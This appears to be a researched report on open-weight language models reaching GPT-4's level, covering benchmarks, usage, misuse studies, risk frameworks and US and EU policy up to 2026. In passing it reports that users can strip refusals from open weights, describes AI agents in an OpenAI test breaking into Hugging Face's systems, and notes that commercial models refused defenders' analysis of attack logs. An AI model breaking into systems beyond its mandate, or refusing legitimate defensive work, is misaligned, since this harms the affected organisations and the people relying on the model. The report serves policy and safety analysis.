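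A small model narrowly beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on two measures a month before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Google's Gemma 2 27B, released in June 2024, scored 36% to GPT-4's 31% on GPQA Diamond and 1286 to 1275 on the Arena. But its 57% on MMLU-Pro was well below the 64.8% that Meta reported for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B is a stronger example. In September 2024 it scored 70% on MMLU-Pro. It also scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, five points higher than the first version of GPT-4 Turbo. It was probably further behind GPT-4 in factual recall, where small models tend to do worst.

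### How many people used them

Meta counted more than 300 million Llama downloads by July 2024, and Björkegren gives a later figure of nearly 350 million. Neither figure approximates the number of users, because an automated system may download the same file many times and a cloud company needs only one copy to serve any number of customers. The totals also cover every Llama model since 2023, most of them far smaller than the 405B model.

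The number of models shared publicly gives some idea of how many people adapted them. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. That total includes original models, abandoned experiments and quantized copies as well as real adaptations, and it excludes versions that companies kept private. Five of the ten most downloaded were general-purpose advanced models less than a year old. The largest models in the top ten were about 400 times the size of the smallest, so a ranking by downloads is a poor measure of how much advanced ability people were using.

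Özcan and colleagues also cite data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It recorded nearly 150,000 public projects using generative AI in 2024, 98% more than the year before. Some of these projects may use a closed model through an API, so the growth cannot all be credited to open weights.

The share of API traffic that goes to open-weight models would be a better measure of use. One study that Björkegren cites tracked this share in a single online marketplace and found that it rose and fell with the models' relative prices and abilities, which suggests that customers treated open and closed models as substitutes. But a marketplace that resells many models attracts customers who like to switch, and its data leave out those who buy directly from OpenAI. A figure for the whole market would require records from OpenAI, other sellers of closed models and every company that hosts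 open ones, and it would still leave out models run on private servers.

### What a developer can withdraw

OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its standard API on 23 October 2026, three years and seven months after releasing it. Four days later, *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that OpenAI had switched off the June 2023 version and GPT-4 Turbo. endoflife.date, which tracks when software support ends, gives the same date. OpenAI had announced the shutdown in April, and by November it had removed both models from its list of upcoming shutdowns.

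OpenAI still has the weights and could bring the model back. It says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Everyone else had to move to a newer model, and OpenAI advises them to first compare its answers, speed and cost with the old one's. Under its policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but the last two GPT-4o versions have only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027.

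OpenAI said the April list was meant to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. Several customers objected in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum. One asked OpenAI to spare the fine-tuned models that people had spent a long time adjusting. Another planned to switch to Mistral AI, Chinese or other open models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. These few angry posts show why some people valued a model that nobody could switch off, but not how many customers left.

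Meta learned early that it could not take back model weights once they had leaked. In February 2023 it offered the first Llama only to approved researchers and officials. Someone leaked the files on 3 March, and Björkegren writes that Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down as they spread. In July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

The same applies to Llama 3.1 405B. Meta could delete its own copies and ask Hugging Face to do likewise, but people who had already downloaded the files could keep using and sharing them. If Meta finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it.

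## Did open release of GPT-4-level models make misuse more likely?

Open release of GPT-4-level models probably made misuse only slightly more likely. In Meta's own tests, people with Llama 3.1 405B did not do significantly better at hacking exercises, or at planning a chemical or biological attack, than people with only the internet. The hacking study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and neither result applies to the much stronger open-weight models of 2026.

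### Less warning and no recall

A developer that keeps its model closed can watch how customers use it, block accounts, and change or withdraw the model. The lag before an open-weight model matches a closed one therefore gives everyone else time to prepare for misuse. If someone had found a dangerous use for GPT-4 in its first few months, governments and software companies would have had about a year before anyone could download an equally good model. A four-month lag would have left them almost no time.

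Once a model's weights are public, its developer can neither revoke access nor monitor use, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Some oversight remains because most people used the 405B model through cloud companies, which can look for abuse on their own servers. Hugging Face can also delete files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misusers but not to motivated ones.

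Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can remove those refusals. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it. Attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. Their warning holds for stronger models but goes too far for those already released, since a year of wide availability without a catastrophe is some evidence that those models are safe.

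### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm that open release adds to what closed models, search engines and other tools already allow. They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. **Threat.** Specify who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. **Existing risk.** Describe how much of this harm happens without open models.
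3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already limits it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Marginal risk.** Give evidence of what open models add.
5. **New defences.** Estimate how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. **Uncertainty.** State the assumptions behind the analysis.

The team applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could still be right, but none of them alone shows whether open models increased the risk or left it unchanged.

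Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open ones. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made the images easy for non-experts to produce and had already caused harm. The second case involves image generators, not language models like Llama, but it shows that the framework does not always favour open release.

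The researchers acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and covers only threats that someone has thought of. Some of them worked at Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, all of which promote open models.

The answer also depends on the baseline. When Mistral AI released Mistral Large 2, it could have argued that the model added almost no risk, because Llama 3.1 405B had come out the day before. Meta could have pointed to GPT-4 Turbo. Each argument would have been reasonable, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound over successive releases. In an invented example, ten releases that each raise a risk by 5% would together raise it by

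$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 63\%$$

Researchers have still not settled how large the marginal risk is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question.

### Hacking with help from Llama 3.1 405B

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta measured the marginal risk of its own 405B model. Sixty-two Meta employees tried to break into practice computers on Hack The Box, a website for hacking exercises. Half had experience in offensive security, and the others were technical staff without it. Everyone spent an hour on one computer with a search engine, then an hour on another with a search engine and the model. Meta randomised which computer came first.

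Each break-in had four phases: finding out what services the computer was running, spotting a weakness, getting in, and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer checked their claims against a record of the commands they typed.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 | 31 |
| Change in phases completed with 405B | +22% | −6% |
| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
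| p-value | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Participants who felt they learned faster with 405B | 22 | 17 |

The novices completed 32 of 124 phases without the model and 39 with it. No novice gained full control of a computer in either hour. The p-value of 0.34 means that if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about a third of such studies.

Wan and colleagues report no statistically significant benefit from the model, but they acknowledge that a study of this size could detect only large effects. The study can neither confirm nor rule out a real improvement of 22%, which would matter to a criminal group.

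Several features of the design could have biased the result:

- **Practice.** Everyone used the model in the second hour, after an hour of practice, which could make it look more useful than it was.
- **Time pressure.** Some sessions may have run into other meetings. One participant waited for the model's long answers to finish so that the observers would have complete records. Both could make the model look less useful.
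- **Participants.** The "novices" knew how to use a Linux terminal, so they may not represent beginners.
- **Difficulty.** Users of the site rate both computers as easy, and the benefit could be different on harder ones.

Meta gave participants a version of the model without moderation, which makes the study a better guide to misuse than a test of the ordinary chat model. But Meta did not train the model further for hacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that a worst-case assessment has to include this kind of malicious fine-tuning, because people can alter an open-weight model after its release.

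### Comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo

The volunteer study compared the 405B model with a search engine, not with a closed model. Wan and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 Turbo in automated tests. In one, each model tried to talk a simulated victim into an unsafe action, such as opening a malicious attachment. Human graders scored the attempts from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, the 405B model 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The evidence is thin because four people graded only ten conversations per model and a language model played the victims.

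The 405B model did about 22% better than GPT-4 Turbo at exploiting flaws in very small programs. It failed at a more realistic task, a simulated ransomware attack on a Windows server. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the model found the server's open services but never broke in during 23 runs.

Llama 3.1 405B could do little that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't, but its use was harder to oversee. OpenAI could close the account of a customer who used GPT-4 Turbo for fraud, whereas someone running Llama on a private server had no such account to close. Meta released a filter, Llama Guard 3, that cloud companies could use to block harmful requests, but people running their own copies of Llama could leave it out.

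### Planning a chemical or biological attack

In a second study, Meta gave teams of two six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. Control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3 models that could search the web, run calculations and draw on hundreds of preloaded scientific papers.

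Specialists in biology, chemistry and operations scored each plan for accuracy, detail, how well it avoided detection and how likely it was to succeed. They used a Delphi process, a structured way to reduce differences between experts' judgments. Teams with Llama did not score significantly higher, even when Meta looked separately at the 70B and 405B models and at chemical and biological scenarios. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger from chemical and biological weapons.

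Unlike the hacking study, this one used separate control teams, so practice could not explain a difference between the groups. Meta says it calculated in advance how many teams it needed. But its paper gives neither the number of teams nor their scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large a benefit the study could have missed. Meta designed both studies and had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer. It consulted outside specialists, but no independent group has published a replication.

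Other research from the period supports Meta's result. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review, found that every study comparing language models against internet access alone reported a non-significant increase in risk. One of these studies had 45 participants, and several small studies can all miss a modest effect, so the results do not show that the benefit was zero. An earlier exercise with undergraduates suggested that models could help, but it had no internet-only group for comparison. The review also points out that an attacker needs more than knowledge, which is most of what a written plan tests.

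### Llama in Chinese military research

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT on Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023. A paper by six researchers described it as a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, according to Dawn's version of the report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta’s Llama* (2024). Two of their three institutions belonged to the People's Liberation Army's main research body. Other papers described using Llama 2 in electronic warfare and Llama in police work.

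Meta called the work unauthorised, but the ban on military use in its licence had not prevented it.

It is much less clear whether the Chinese military gained anything. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not define performance or say whether anyone had put the tool into service. Reuters could not confirm its abilities.

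The team used only 100,000 military dialogues, but it was adapting a finished model, which takes far less data than training one. Alibaba used only about ten times as many examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president and one of Kapoor's co-authors, doubted that the team had achieved much with so little data, but her comparison with the trillions of tokens used to train models is misleading.

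The case is weak evidence about GPT-4-level models. Llama 2 13B was well below that level, and by June 2024 Chinese researchers could have used stronger models from Alibaba or DeepSeek. If Meta had never published Llama 2, the team would probably have built the tool on another model.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, mathematically models how long a particular attacker or defender needs to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model. The lag, by contrast, compares only release dates.

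A group may be able to use a model long before or long after its weights are openly released. A government agency might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or train its own model well before any open release. A small hospital might have to wait until well after the release if it lacks the hardware to run the model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it in July 2026, but recommended running it on at least 64 AI chips.

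Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate λ per year. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model is worth *q* to the group, releasing it adds an expected

$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

to what the group can do at that time. The next table applies the formula after one year, using Commey's illustrative rates and assuming the model is equally useful to everyone.

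| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39*q* |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50*q* |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | About 0% | About *q* |

In this example, release helps opportunistic attackers most, then defenders, then sophisticated attackers, who probably already have a substitute. But if defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, at rates of 1.5 and 0.2 respectively, release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' ability as to defenders'.

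Commey's formula for a defender's head start also puts numbers on the argument about warning time. Suppose defenders get a model first and finish deploying protection at rate μ, while attackers find substitutes at rate λ_S and everyone gets the model after τ years. The chance that the defenders finish first is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

With Commey's baseline values, defenders take five months on average to prepare. Their chance of finishing in time is 72% if the lag, τ, is 16 months and 50% if it is 4 months. If they take two years on average, the chances fall to 29% and 13%. A shorter lag leaves less time to prepare, but even a long lag is of little use to slow defenders.

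All these rates are assumptions. Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs to see which release policy gave the best outcome. Open weights with default safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, and permanently controlled access in 18.3%. With wider ranges for the inputs, controlled access did best in 32.3%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

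Open weights have helped a defender in at least one real case. In July 2026, AI agents from an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. One incident is not enough to establish how often closed models hinder defenders.

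### Models at GPT-4's level

Sophisticated attackers probably gained little from the open-weight models of 2024, because they could already pay for GPT-4, and a state could train or adapt another model. Opportunistic attackers already had search engines and ordinary ChatGPT accounts, so they mainly gained freedom from monitoring. That may have led to more phishing and fraud, since Llama 3.1 405B was nearly as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo, but nobody has measured the effect. For chemical and biological attacks, the studies found no clear benefit over using the internet alone.

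The 16-month wait for an open-weight model at GPT-4's level also made these releases safer, because people discovered many of GPT-4's dangerous uses during that time.

### Stronger models

Llama 3.1 405B could not break into a single server in 2024, but by 2026 GLM-5.2 was only months behind the leading closed models in AISI's cyber tests. Kapoor and colleagues had rated the marginal risk of people using open models to find software flaws as low because they assumed better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, but that assumption is now much weaker.

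The evidence on biological weapons has changed too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. These safeguards protect much less once a model's weights are public. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards.

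Developers can reduce the risk before release. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though it may also remove useful knowledge. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them for harmful tasks and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

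Openly releasing a stronger model is therefore more likely to increase misuse than the 2024 releases were, especially misuse by people who could not otherwise get a comparable model. The size of the increase is unknown, and this uncertainty matters more because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model after publishing its weights. A developer that withholds a harmless model can still publish it a few months later.

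## How did governments respond to the shrinking lag?

Governments mostly left open-weight models alone. The European Union put duties on the developers of the largest models, whether or not they publish the weights. In July 2024 the United States chose to monitor open-weight models, and it later exempted them from an export rule and from a voluntary review of new models. Only the export rule accounted for the gap between open and closed models, and the US government dropped that rule before companies had to comply.

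### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers wanted to identify the most capable models before anyone had tested them, so they based their criterion on training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance.

| Rule | Threshold | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Above | In force since August 2024 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Below | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
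| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute | Below | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights.

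Developers who release a smaller model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the paperwork required by the EU's AI Act. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is too large to qualify. The smaller Llama 3.1 models do not qualify either, because their licence restricts companies with very many users, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude such licences. The Act came into force nine days after Meta released the models. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

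President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected those weights, and how the models did in safety tests. The order set no limits on publishing weights, but asked the Department of Commerce for advice on the subject.

SB 1047 would have gone furthest. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, undergo outside audits and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill had no exemption for open weights, though it limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Unless someone else had spent a great deal of compute on the changes,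 the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions were safe, which is hard to promise when anyone can remove the model's refusals.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, released three months after the veto, gave this objection some support by matching or beating Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with about 3% of the compute that SB 1047 required for coverage. Its training compute was also well below the EU's threshold, as was Qwen2.5-72B's. The AI Act allows for such cases by letting the Commission designate a smaller model as a systemic risk and change the threshold. In 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ figure but mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

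### The advice to monitor

On 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released the 405B model, the Department of Commerce gave the advice Biden had asked for. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments, two public events and existing research. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the size given in Biden's order. NTIA pointed out that this definition had quickly become outdated, since Llama 3 8B was too small to meet it but outscored Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

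The agency counted only the additional risks and benefits of open-weight models. To decide whether to restrict future models, it compared them with open-weight models already in circulation. It found that no existing model, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. In cybersecurity, it thought phishing might be the largest added risk in the near term. It weighed the risks against benefits such as independent safety research, more competition, and the option for hospitals and banks to use AI without sending data to the model's developer.

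NTIA considered three policies. Restricting the release of weights could keep dangerous models from criminals and rival states, but would hold back research and might drive developers abroad. Restrictions would also do little if other countries kept publishing, and some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as free speech. Accepting or promoting openness could help researchers and small businesses, and a hands-off version would burden developers least, but the government might miss new dangers. NTIA recommended the third policy, monitoring, because the evidence did not yet justify restrictions but did not rule them out for later models. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

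The proposed system would give each risk a set of indicators, thresholds and possible responses. NTIA illustrated it with a model that helps someone build a weapon. Officials would ask how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If only someone with a specialised doctorate could build the weapon, using heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. If an average adult could build it with the same materials, the government would consider restricting the model. If someone with a master's degree could build it with materials that any specialist supplier may sell, the government could restrict either the model or the materials. NTIA offered the scheme as an example and did not propose these exact thresholds.

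One of NTIA's indicators was the lag, which it called the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open-weight model, because nobody can reliably remove it afterwards. But NTIA also wanted substantial evidence of danger before restricting anything, and warned that such evidence might come only after a release. Officials can get earlier evidence by testing the newest closed model as a preview of what open-weight models will soon do, then use the lag to prepare. A shorter lag leaves them less time to do so.

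### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the US Department of Commerce issued a regulation that took account of the gap between open and closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended US export controls from AI chips to model weights. Exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau would normally have refused, though it made exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories if they met security conditions. Foreign customers could still have used the models through an API.

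The bureau left published weights out of the controls because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones, and concluded that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. The rule also let people fine-tune an open-weight model with a relatively small amount of extra compute without making the model subject to the controls.

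The threshold for closed models could also rise. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by a US law firm, the rule exempted any model trained with less compute than the most advanced published one. A closed model therefore needed a licence only if

$$C_{\text{closed}} > \max\left(10^{26},\; C_{\text{open}}\right)$$

where *C* is training compute and *C*_open belongs to the most advanced published model. With Llama 3.1 405B as that model, the threshold would have stayed at 10²⁶. If Meta had then published a more advanced model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI could have exported a closed one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence. This makes sense, because there is little point in guarding a closed model when anyone can download one that is just as good.

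Compute was a poor measure of an open-weight model's capability, however. A model trained with as little compute as DeepSeek-V3, released three weeks earlier, could have matched a closed model above the threshold without moving the threshold. As open-weight models improved, the adjustment could only loosen the controls on closed models. The bureau would have had to write new rules to control open ones.

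Under the chip controls, the bureau set limits for approved data-centre companies in most countries outside the group of close allies. These would keep their chip clusters about 12 months behind those needed for the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimated at the time that open-weight models also lagged by a year, though the two figures measure different things. By early 2026 the open-weight lag averaged four months, so a foreign company could download a model much closer to the frontier than the bureau had wanted it to be able to train.

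On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The bureau did not send a final rule for White House review until February 2026, and Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) quotes an official agenda that refers to rescinding only "portions" of the original.

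### What a shorter lag means for policy

Epoch AI argued in a 2024 study that the lag gives governments and AI companies time to assess new abilities before they reach open-weight models. Whether the lag is long enough to be useful depends on what they need to do. NTIA published its report five months after requesting comments, which is longer than the average lag in early 2026. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began 20 months after EU negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, which is longer than the 16 months open-weight models needed to match GPT-4.

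A few months may be enough to test a model or repair software, but only if people act quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, so the practical response is to deliver updates faster. NTIA made a similar point in 2024, writing that the most effective measures often have nothing to do with the weights.

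Elizabeth Seger of Demos, a British think tank, told Time that policy should depend on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. If it grows, dangerous abilities will appear first in closed models, whose developers are easier to regulate. If it shrinks, governments have to consider regulating open development, where there is "no central, regulatable entity". That is true of the people who download and modify a model, but less so of the original developer, because training a model like Llama 3.1 405B takes a large company and thousands of chips. Both the AI Act and SB 1047 put their duties on that company. But by the end of 2024, five developers in four countries had published models in GPT-4's range, so no single government could have regulated them all.

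Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with the 405B model on 23 July 2024. He wrote that developers want models they can adapt, run privately and keep, and that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform. He also said that open models should be safer because more people can examine them, and that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold off individual criminals. He doubted that closed models would stay secret from China, because spies can steal a file that fits on a portable drive. He thought that closing American models would mostly hurt small companies, universities and allies.

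Zuckerberg's argument about criminals is the weakest, because a defender with more computers still has to find and fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. His argument about China has held up better, since an American ban on open weights would not have stopped DeepSeek or Alibaba. He also had commercial reasons. As he wrote, Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so it loses less than OpenAI would by giving them away. Meta has since become less consistent about openness, and released its 2026 model Muse Spark without publishing the weights.

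The US government began to use open-weight models as well as regulate them. In November 2024, days after Reuters reported on the Chinese military's use of Llama, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its models, despite the licence's ban on military use.

### Rules in 2026

The EU has kept its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and still treats open and closed models above it alike. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules also cover foreign developers who offer models in the EU, though it would be hard to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no European business, or to remove its model from people's computers.

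US policy focuses on closed models. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. It calls for a classified test of cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The White House has not published the resulting framework, but people briefed on it told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, without defining either (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

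The White House has not explained the exclusion, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons for it. A safety review achieves little if users can remove a model's safeguards afterwards, and the administration wants American companies to publish more models that can compete with China's. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has said he wants the whole world to prefer American open-source AI.

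Critics quoted by Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) worry that excluding open-weight models from the framework could hurt the companies it seems to favour, because customers may prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Fortune also notes that the framework leaves out the models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Including them might have changed little, since Chinese developers have no reason to join a voluntary American scheme. Officials were separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models.

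The review could still give the early warning that NTIA had in mind. If officials see a closed model 30 days before its release and an equally good open-weight model follows four months after that release, they have about five months to prepare. They would need to track how far behind open-weight models are. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had been measuring this, has no role in Trump's order.
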